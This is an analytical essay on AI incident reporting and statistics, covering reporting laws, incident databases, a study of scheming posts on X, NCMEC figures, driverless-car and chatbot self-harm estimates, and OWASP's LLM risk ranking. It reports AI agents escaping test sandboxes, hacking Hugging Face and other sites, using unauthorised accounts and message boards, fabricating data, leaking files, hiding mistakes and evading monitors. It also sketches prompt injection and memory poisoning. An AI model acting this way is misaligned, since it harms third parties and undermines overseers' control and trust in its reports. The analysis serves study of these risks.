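None of these laws requires anyone to make the reports public. In the EU, different reports go to different bodies, and nobody has the job of combining them. A company can therefore obey the law in full without adding anything to the AIID or AIM.

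Many incidents also fall below the reporting thresholds. California and New York would not require a company to report events like the missing-dog scam or Discord's mistaken bans, for example. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

Near misses are another gap. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also suggests testing "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early, candid reports. These would address the problem McGregor describes if they shielded companies from some legal consequences.

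### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested both the laws and most of the filters. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. During a test of their hacking skills, they had got out of the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

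For five days, the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it. The OECD's AIM entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated the day OpenAI disclosed its role. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the databases might have listed the attack as the work of unknown criminals, or not listed it at all.

Some people at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident and repaired the damage, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.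 An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and staff made the connection the next day.

One team can therefore notice something odd without the organisation recognising an incident. Detection also depends on where a company looks. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company found afterwards that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

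Wheatley (2026) gives a different account in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, saying that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. The dates make this unlikely, because only ten days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's announcement. But the claim that OpenAI made the connection itself comes from OpenAI, and Hugging Face had already gone public by then.

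GovAI notes that California officials judged the breach below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation of such incidents or routine sharing of the lessons by developers with the rest of the industry.

### What OpenAI found in its own records

OpenAI then reviewed what else its models had done. By 28 July, it had found that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It had found nothing else as severe.

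On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. It also published six reports from the previous six months. In these cases, according to Wheatley, agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes.

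More incidents became public within days. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. By 26 September, the company had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October, it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, points out that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

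These figures can't be added together because they count different things: accounts, reports, organisations and incidents. One incident may affect dozens of organisations. The figures also don't show that OpenAI's agents behaved worse each month. Many of the events were months old when OpenAI disclosed them, so the list grew at least partly because the company searched more widely. At the end of June, the public databases had no record of what its agents had been doing since May.

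OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running account of the investigation, describes the Hugging Face breach as still the most severe case the company had identified. It was also one of the first to become public, probably because the victim had a capable security team and was willing to speak up. When nobody outside OpenAI noticed an incident, the public had to wait for the company to search its records and publish what it found.

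### Why tens of thousands of incidents are not a rate of harm

On 26 September 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). The newest entry in the AIID that month was number 1697. These two numbers alone don't show that the database misses well over nine-tenths of all AI incidents.

But they count different things. Mills's unnamed sources counted episodes in which a model did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard or trying to avoid a monitor. So far, investigators have not linked most of these episodes to real-world harm.

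The total also mixes tests with real use, and in some of the tests staff were trying to make a model misbehave. In one kind of test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic stressed that the model could not complete the task without escaping. Such tests are weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves when a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet.

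The total, A, includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. If a barrier stops an agent that would otherwise have caused harm, the episode adds to A but not to the number of harms.

The total depends on how much testing the companies do, which Mills's sources put at hundreds of thousands of runs or more. If a model misbehaves in 1.5% of runs, 200,000 runs will produce 3,000 incidents and 2 million runs will produce 30,000. A company that tests its models ten times as much will find about ten times as many incidents, even if the models are no more dangerous, so comparing companies by this count would make the most careful one look the worst.

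Suppose there were 30,000 episodes, 27,000 from tests and 3,000 from real use. If one in ten of the real-use episodes succeeded, and one in ten of those successes hurt somebody, there would be 30 incidents of the kind that databases try to record. Calculating a rate of harm would also require the number of tasks the agents had carried out for real users.

With different assumptions, the 30 could easily be 3 or 300, so the total isn't a reason for reassurance either. The total is good evidence that AI agents often attempt things they should not, and that outsiders see very little of it. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face breach as a one-off, while other executives and safety researchers have limited confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour. A breakdown of the episodes by setting and outcome, with the number of runs for each, would help settle who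 is right.

### Searching social media for scheming

Users also see AI systems misbehave, and some of them post screenshots. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched these posts for *scheming*. They define it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or users intend. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring a direct instruction.

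The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts made on X (formerly Twitter) between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained words that suggested scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them as irrelevant, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

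Most of the evidence was moderate at best. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular programming library, who had rejected a change the agent proposed. Most of the harms the researchers found were minor or easy to reverse, though a few people lost years of data.

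Incidents rose about 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers say models may have become more prone to scheme, but people may also have used agents more or changed what they reported.

The AIID held only a small fraction of these incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute this to the database's reliance on news, since journalists prefer emotional stories with measurable harm to technical ones about coding agents. Scope probably explains part of the gap too, because the AIID requires at least a near harm, while the study also counts misbehaviour that harmed nobody.

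The count of 698 could be too high. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, where the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they picked those posts to include every behaviour they had identified, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. Real cases are so rare that if the model wrongly passed just one in 500 of the screened posts, about 370 of the 895 would be mistakes. Screenshots can also be fake. Even with a genuine one, it is often hard to tell whether an agent that falsely reports finishing a task is deceiving its user or is mistaken.

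Other problems make the count too low. People who work in technology are over-represented on X, so the study probably missed a lot of AI misbehaviour in schools, hospitals and ordinary chatbot use. Professional developers often cannot share transcripts because of confidentiality rules, and less technical users may not realise anything unusual happened. Scheming is covert by definition, so users can post about it only if the AI system fails to hide it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, and that nobody can tell by how much without access to AI developers' internal monitoring data.

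## Does a rising count mean that the risk is rising?

Cases of AI scheming reported on X rose almost fivefold within five months, but the researchers who counted them could not say whether AI agents had started to behave worse. Most rising counts are ambiguous in the same way. People may be using AI systems more, each use may be doing more harm, or a larger share of the same harm may be reaching the record because journalists have become more interested or somebody has started to search harder.

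These causes multiply. If E is the exposure and h is the number of harms per unit of exposure, then E × h harms occur, and the logged count is

L = E × h × r

Suppose that people hold three times as many conversations with a chatbot as they did the year before, each conversation is half as likely to cause harm, and the share of harms that get recorded doubles. The number of harms rises by half (3 × 0.5) and the logged count triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though each conversation is safer.

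E × h equals A × (1 − b), the number of attempts that get past the defences, so h measures residual risk per use. It can fall because a system makes fewer dangerous mistakes or because the defences catch more of them. In the second case, the underlying risk may be rising while h falls.

Attention to one kind of incident can draw more attention to it. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post in 2026 called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Most AIID entries start with a news article, so a story like this can lead to more entries even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

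The breadth of the search matters at least as much. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 AI incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. A researcher who used the AIID one year and AIM the next would see the count rise about 24-fold.

Counts can also appear to fall because incidents are reported late. Among the 75 driverless-car incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AIID, the average delay before a report was 170 days. Counts for the most recent months therefore tend to be too low until the late reports arrive.

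### How one company's scanner moved a national total

American online platforms must report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. NCMEC received 67,000 reports in which the platform had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" in 2024, and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times reported the figure under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill then cited the article.

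Amazon filed 380,000 of those reports, and none of them concerned an AI-generated image. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had been scanning the data it collected to train AI models and reporting anything that matched a list of known abuse images. The reporting form had a single box for everything to do with generative AI, so a match with an old photograph in a training set looked the same as a newly generated picture.

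For all of 2025, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives 1.5 million AI-related reports, including 1.1 million from Amazon. Most of Amazon's reports did not involve abuse material, because the company had set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches so as not to miss anything. When Amazon had people check its 1,098,047 reports, they confirmed 4,376, and the company retracted the rest.

Amazon removed the flagged images before training its models, so even the confirmed reports describe a precaution being taken. This defence made a danger look larger because each use of it generated a report, whereas in the preparedness paradox a danger looks small because a defence succeeded.

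Some of the rise still appears to be real. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 182,000 of the reports from other companies involved offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. That is well above the 67,000 AI-related reports of every kind in 2024. Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase now looks too strong. But some of the remaining rise may also come from companies checking more carefully, and another 133,000 reports had too little information to show how AI was involved.

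Amazon says it has substantially reduced its false alarms in 2026, so the 2026 total may be far lower than the original total for 2025. Like the earlier surge, that drop would be weak evidence of a change in risk.

### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework to stop analysts from treating raw incident counts as a measure of how risk is changing. An analyst first writes a *monitoring question* that specifies four things, abbreviated SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted, and the timeframe. For driverless cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. Writing the question first forces the analyst to choose a denominator before seeing which one gives the more striking answer.

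The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. At Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources into an estimate. At Tier 3, experts supply a plausible range. At Tier 4, the analyst abstains because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The result gets the confidence level of the least certain estimate used.

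The two trends together determine the class:

| Class | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep watching in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Possibly nothing more |
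| Unclassifiable | One or both trends unclear | One or both trends unclear | Collect better data |

This table doesn't show total harm, which grows in a "Mitigating" year whenever exposure rises faster than harm per use falls, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The name "Mitigating" also suggests that safeguards lowered the rate, which the arithmetic can't establish. Crashes per mile would also fall if an operator added many easy roads to its service area.

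The framework does not work for some questions. The researchers could not classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, because they had only a handful of documented cases a year and no good figure for how often state and local police use the technology. They also could not classify cyberattacks on large financial firms, because failed attacks mostly go unreported.

In two other cases they reached a verdict of "Mitigating":

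| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported driverless-car crashes | 537 | 1,021 | 1.90 |
| Driverless miles | 57 million | 187 million | 3.28 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | 0.58 |
| Harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| All chatbot conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3.00 |
| Share of these conversations that were harmful | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

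The ratios here come from the paper's estimates. The paper gives the 2025 crash rate as 5.4, but 1,021 divided by 187 is closer to 5.5. For the chatbots, it prints the change in harm per conversation as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but that fraction is upside down. Harm grew 1.67-fold while exposure tripled, so the change is 1.67 divided by 3, or 0.56.

### Driverless cars

The crash counts come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which has required companies to report driverless crashes since 2021. NHTSA does not collect mileage, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from an industry association's running totals of 70 million miles by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. They assumed the miles were spread evenly over the months, which gave 57 million for 2024.

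For 2025 they started with Waymo, the largest operator, whose announcements implied that it had driven about 170 million miles in total by December. To estimate Waymo's share of the industry's miles, they averaged its share of the association's miles (about 49%) and its share of the crash reports (68%). This gave roughly 300 million miles for the whole industry to date, including 187 million in 2025.

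The 68% does not belong in that average. A company's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if it crashes as often per mile as its competitors, and the crash rate is the unknown here. Using 49% alone, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% alone, it would be about 7.5. Both are lower than 9.4, so the rate falls either way, though by different amounts.

A later estimate for Waymo is similar. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, or about 5.6 per million. This is only a partial check on the earlier estimate because both rely on Waymo's mileage announcements.

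A change in the reporting rules is harder to dismiss. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA narrowed the list of crashes that companies must report, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies can now leave out a crash in which another vehicle hit the driverless car, the damage was no more than $1,000 and nothing more serious happened. Usually only one company now has to report each crash, whereas several might have reported it before. Both changes lower the 2025 count relative to 2024.

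At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 crashes. For the new rules to explain the whole fall, they would have had to remove about 740 of these from the count. If the reported crashes were spread evenly over the year, those 740 would be more than half of all crashes after mid-June.

Many driverless crashes are trivial. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police. Only 28% of those from 2021 to 2024 clearly qualified, or 36% including doubtful cases. NHTSA also intended the damage threshold to filter out many cases in which another driver hit a stationary car. The crash rate probably fell, but probably by less than the 42% in the table.

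Mengesha and colleagues give "Mitigating" a weight of 91%, but they assume that the crash counts are accurate to within about 10%, which is optimistic after the rule change.

A better comparison would use only crashes that companies had to report in both years, such as those in which an airbag deployed or the car hit a pedestrian. Companies also had to report crashes that led to a tow in both years, but towing is a poor measure of severity because operators tow a driverless car that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the driverless car was towed, compared with 159 after which the other vehicle was towed.

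NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives a similar warning about the agency's own data. It describes the reports as an early-warning system for defects and says that NHTSA did not design them for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Companies whose cars record and transmit more data may report more crashes simply because they learn of more.

### Chatbots and self-harm

There is no compulsory reporting for chatbots. The monitoring question is how many conversations there are in which a US user seeks support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were actually about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

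For December 2025, for example, the researchers started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 850 million. Some 18% of them, or 153 million, were in the United States. ChatGPT received a little over 60% of the traffic to the main AI services, so the researchers scaled this up to about 243 million US users of all chatbots. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to 243 million people gives about 365,000 a week, or nearly 1.6 million a month.

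They then estimated how many of these conversations went badly. From OpenAI's published tests, they inferred that ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable responses 60% of the time until July 2025. The rate fell to 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 launched, and to 8% from October. For December, 8% of 1.6 million conversations is roughly 130,000 harmful ones. They added up the monthly figures to get each year's total.

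The conclusion depends less on the user numbers than it seems to. Harmful conversations are calculated as a percentage of all relevant conversations, so an error that doubled the number of users in both years would double both quantities and leave the ratio unchanged. The fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures about its own models, and user growth affects only how much weight each month gets.

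Those figures have several weaknesses. OpenAI measured the responses on conversations chosen for being challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. It published nothing on models older than GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is an extrapolation. Mengesha and colleagues also assume that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did, although ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking. They note that most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are keen users of companion chatbots such as Character.AI. ChatGPT's improvement is weak evidence that those chatbots became safer too.

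Annual totals also don't show changes within the year, as the researchers acknowledge. The yearly total of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, but their assumptions, applied month by month, give about 130,000 in January 2024, about 640,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025.

### Why the verdict gets only 58.6%

In the chatbot case, Mengesha and colleagues give a weight of 58.6% to "Mitigating", 31.6% to "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "Escalating". The 58.6% is lower than the chance that harm per conversation fell.

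The analyst first gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, u. The true value then has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. For self-harm, the researchers chose a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A computer draws thousands of random values for the four quantities from log-normal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale) and classifies each draw. For each one it calculates

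change in harm per use = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

where H is the number of harms and the subscripts mark the two periods. A result within 0.05 of zero, or about 5% either way, counts as flat.

With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82.3% of draws and rises in about 13.6%, so on the researchers' assumptions the chance that it fell is about 82%. The framework then applies a penalty for disagreement about the direction. It subtracts the rises from the falls, which leaves about 69%, and assigns the rest to "Unclassifiable". It divides the 69% between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in proportion to the original draws, which gives about 59% and 10%.

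The penalty is a reasonable precaution because it stops a near-even result from looking like a finding. But the result depends heavily on uncertainty factors the researchers set by rough judgement. If the factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, "Mitigating" would drop to about 39% and "Unclassifiable" would overtake it at about 49%. The classifier also draws harm and exposure independently, although here the researchers calculated one from the other. The real uncertainty is in OpenAI's percentages, which the classifier does not treat separately.

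### Does a stable bias cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because stable biases cancel out. The algebra is right. If a database records the same share of harms in both periods, r appears on both sides of the comparison and drops out:

L₂ / L₁ = (H₂ × r) / (H₁ × r) = H₂ / H₁

A database that misses 99% of harms can therefore show the trend correctly, as long as it goes on missing 99%. Suppose that the use of some system doubles and harm per use falls by a quarter:

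| | Year 1 | Year 2, same recorded share | Year 2, recorded share doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Recorded share | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Logged count | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Logged count per million uses | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Apparent class | | Mitigating | Escalating |

The same year looks like an improvement or a setback depending on whether the database recorded 1% or 2% of the harms. Harm per use fell by a quarter, but recorded harm per use would still rise if the share of harms recorded grew by more than a third.

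The researchers do attach the condition that the measurement protocol stays fixed. Analysts can keep their own search terms and definitions fixed, but they cannot control whether journalists lose interest or victims start calling lawyers.

In the self-harm case, AIID matches rose sixfold while estimated harm rose only 1.67-fold, so the recorded share must have grown about 3.6-fold if the estimates are right. Dividing the matches by the number of relevant conversations would suggest that harm per conversation had doubled. Counting only the cases about individuals, which rose from two to six, would still show no improvement. Mengesha and colleagues avoid this error by using the databases only as a lower bound on harm. But that bound, between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm for 2025, is so far below the estimate of 4 million that the incident data contributed almost nothing to the verdict.

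Laws can have an even larger effect on the share of cases that gets recorded. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, a twelvefold increase. Between those years, the REPORT Act began requiring platforms to report such cases. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and considers the new figure more realistic.

Better reporting can raise a count more when the database holds a smaller share of the incidents that occur. If a database already holds 86% of robotaxi deaths, better reporting can raise the count by a sixth at most. If it holds one in 3,000 wrongful rejections by hiring software, better reporting could multiply the count a thousandfold. Better reporting can therefore distort trends in deaths much less than trends in diffuse harms, although deaths are often too few to show a trend.

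Abraham and colleagues try to correct for changes in attention. For deepfakes, their model includes the number of Google searches for the word, to separate growth in incidents from growth in interest. But people also search for deepfakes more when deepfakes do more damage, so the correction may remove some of the real increase. The researchers concluded that no such model was adequate by itself, and that expert panels should use these models as one input to their judgement.

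### The falling ratio of incidents to usage

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) attempt the same comparison for frontier AI as a whole in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile, but settled for asking whether incidents or usage had grown faster.

Their incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures cover actions such as banning accounts and reporting to NCMEC. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages, the volume of text models process, and business spending, which counts double. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where the data allowed. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%.

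Trout and colleagues then removed one or two series at a time to see whether the result depended on them. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. It rose sharply in the other, which excluded both the AIID and the lawsuits and left only the companies' disclosures. They attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023.

Such a test can show that no single series drives the result, but it can't detect a bias that several series share. A few volunteers add most of the AIID's entries, and they can hardly record 19 times as many incidents when people use AI 19 times as much. Courts and newspapers have limited capacity too. The index would look the same if harm per use had stayed constant while the share of incidents recorded fell by 80%.

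The paper's separate comparisons fit this suspicion. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025, and lawsuits per dollar fell by 88%. OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports, many of which software can generate automatically, fell by only 12.5% per message between 2024 and 2025, growing 5.1-fold while messages grew 5.8-fold. The periods and denominators differ, so this is only a hint. Trout and colleagues offer another explanation, that OpenAI invested more in detection and so found more violations per message.

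They also acknowledge that three annual data points cannot establish a statistical trend, and that the index mixes harms, allegations and misuse that the companies stopped. A banned account may be a blocked attempt, so a company that gets better at catching misuse raises the index. They therefore call the result directional rather than definitive. They suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the extra reports prompted by publicity, which would make the fall in the AIID series look larger than it was.

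The ratio also doesn't measure how bad each incident is. This matters to the insurers Trout and colleagues write for, because they pay for losses. In 2022, a typical story was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, bereaved families were suing chatbot makers, and a solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results. The company alleged that these statements had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If the number of incidents per use fell by 80% but the average loss per incident grew to more than five times its earlier size, the average loss per use would still rise.

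## Why do expert rankings and incident logs disagree?

Incident counts don't show how serious each incident was, and they leave out dangers that haven't yet caused an incident. Expert surveys can cover both, so many organisations use them to decide which AI risks to tackle first. The resulting rankings often differ greatly from the incident logs. This is often because surveys and logs measure different things, although in some cases one of them may be wrong.

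### A top-ten list and 6,639 records

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a ranked list of the ten most important security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Companies use the list to decide which risks to guard against or test for. Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions. In a prompt injection attack, someone might hide "forward this inbox to me" in an email, hoping that an AI assistant will treat it as an instruction from its user.

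*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), written by two leaders of the OWASP project, compares the experts' ranking with public records. About 29 security practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks by importance. Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and obtained usable labels for 6,639, of which 6,297 came from three databases of software flaws, including CVE, and 342 from AIAAIC.

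Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 risks or marked it as out of scope. A human reviewer labelled 1,200 records, and Lambros and Wilson used those labels as an answer key to correct the counts for labelling errors. They then ranked the risks by their estimated number of incidents.

To compare the two rankings, they calculated Cohen's kappa:

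κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Lambros and Wilson used a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, and got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. They call this weak agreement, but the interval includes both chance-level and moderate agreement, so the data are too thin to show much about how well the rankings match.

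Five risks stood out as the largest mismatches (plausible ranges in brackets):

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through a model's connections to outside tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Weaponised use of LLMs | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

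Memory poisoning means planting false information in the notes an AI agent keeps between sessions. The two ranges fail to overlap only for prompt injection and misinformation. Even so, prompt injection could rank anywhere from 4th to 18th in the data, so "12th" is a loose estimate.

### Correcting counts for labelling errors

A raw count of labels would be misleading, because the models often chose the wrong category. *Precision* is the share of records labelled with a category that belong there. *Recall* is the share of records belonging to a category that the models found. The basic correction is

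true count = labelled count × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the records that don't belong, and dividing by recall adds back the ones the models missed. In this example, the two precision figures are the highest and lowest that Lambros and Wilson measured, and the recall figures are invented:

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled count | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 93% | 13% |
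| Correctly labelled | 93 | 13 |
| Recall | 62% | 26% |
| True count | 150 | 50 |

Both categories have 100 labels, but one has three times as many true cases as the other. Correcting for low precision lowers the estimate and correcting for low recall raises it, so the corrected count exceeds the labelled count only if precision is higher than recall.

In one passage, Lambros and Wilson give the wrong direction for this correction. They write that low-precision categories receive "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise, but noise is a reason to lower a count. Later they correctly describe a modest reduction for categories with precision above 50%, then add that below 50% the correction is larger than the reading itself. That is impossible, because the correction can't remove more labels than were counted. At 13% precision, it removes 87 labels out of 100. The mistake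 may be only in the explanation, since their statistical model uses both precision and recall and they have published the code.

Their assumptions about the AIAAIC records could matter more. Nobody measured the models' precision on these records, so the statistical model starts from an average of 50%. Nobody measured recall for 16 of the 20 categories either, and the statistical model assumes it is about 1%. Lambros and Wilson call this assumption conservative, but in the formula above it would turn ten labelled records into 10 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 500, while 10% recall would give 50. A category's rank can therefore depend on the recall that the statistical model assumes.

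The answer key is also weak. One person, the project's author, labelled all 1,200 records. The labels this reviewer chose before seeing the models' answers differed from the models' consensus about 75% of the time. In the final labels, the reviewer overruled the consensus in 553 cases. Lambros and Wilson blame ambiguous categories for the disagreement and acknowledge that a second reviewer is needed to show how often two careful people would agree.

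Some of the counts are hard to explain. The models classified 863 records as weaponised use of LLMs, a count that Lambros and Wilson attribute to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 came from databases of software flaws, which one would not expect to contain many deepfakes. Lambros and Wilson also describe 2,394 out-of-scope records as real AI harms, such as facial recognition errors and biased hiring tools. By the same arithmetic, at least 2,052 of those came from the flaw databases.

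Lambros and Wilson report that the classifier behind the ranking never marked any record as out of scope, although about 38% of the answer key was. It therefore overfilled several categories with irrelevant records, including misinformation. This makes misinformation's second place less secure than its narrow range suggests.

Lambros and Wilson nevertheless conclude that the expert ranking is robust. Their evidence is that none of the four language models they tested, all from 2024 or 2025, labelled the records better than the original classifier. The classifier's ranking also closely matched one based on the answer key, with a rank correlation of 0.918, where 1 is identical order. These results suggest that a different labelling model would not have changed the ranking derived from the records much, but they can't show that the 29 practitioners were right, because the practitioners were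 judging something else.

Even with perfect labels, a larger gap would remain, because recall in this formula covers only records that reached the collection. Correcting for recall therefore does not correct for a low recorded share, r.

### Do defences keep prompt injection out of the data?

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the data because companies defend against it. On this view, experts rank it first because attackers have so many ways to attempt it, while the data contain only the attempts that succeeded. OWASP's official list gives the same explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). If this is right, prompt injection is a case of the preparedness paradox in which the number of attempts, A, is large and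 the blocked share, b, is high.

The explanation is plausible, but Lambros and Wilson offer it after the fact. They say the counts for memory poisoning and tool attacks are low because these threats are new, and the count for weaponised use is high because it is defined broadly. Each of these explanations may be true, but if every mismatch can be explained separately, hardly any result could have counted against the experts' rankings.

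A bigger problem is that about 95% of the records came from databases of flaws, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. One example is CVE-2026-47644, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The copy of Microsoft's data in STAR Labs' *Copilot Chat (Microsoft Edge)* (2026) gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and marks it "Not Exploited". Stopping attacks doesn't shorten such a list, and security work can lengthen it, because people who look harder find more flaws. Defence could shorten it only by preventing flaws from getting into the software.

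Collections meant to record harms also include security flaws. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in its AIM database, describes a way to extract users' data that researchers at the security company Varonis discovered and Microsoft then patched. Anyone testing the defence explanation would need to separate discoveries like this from attacks on real victims.

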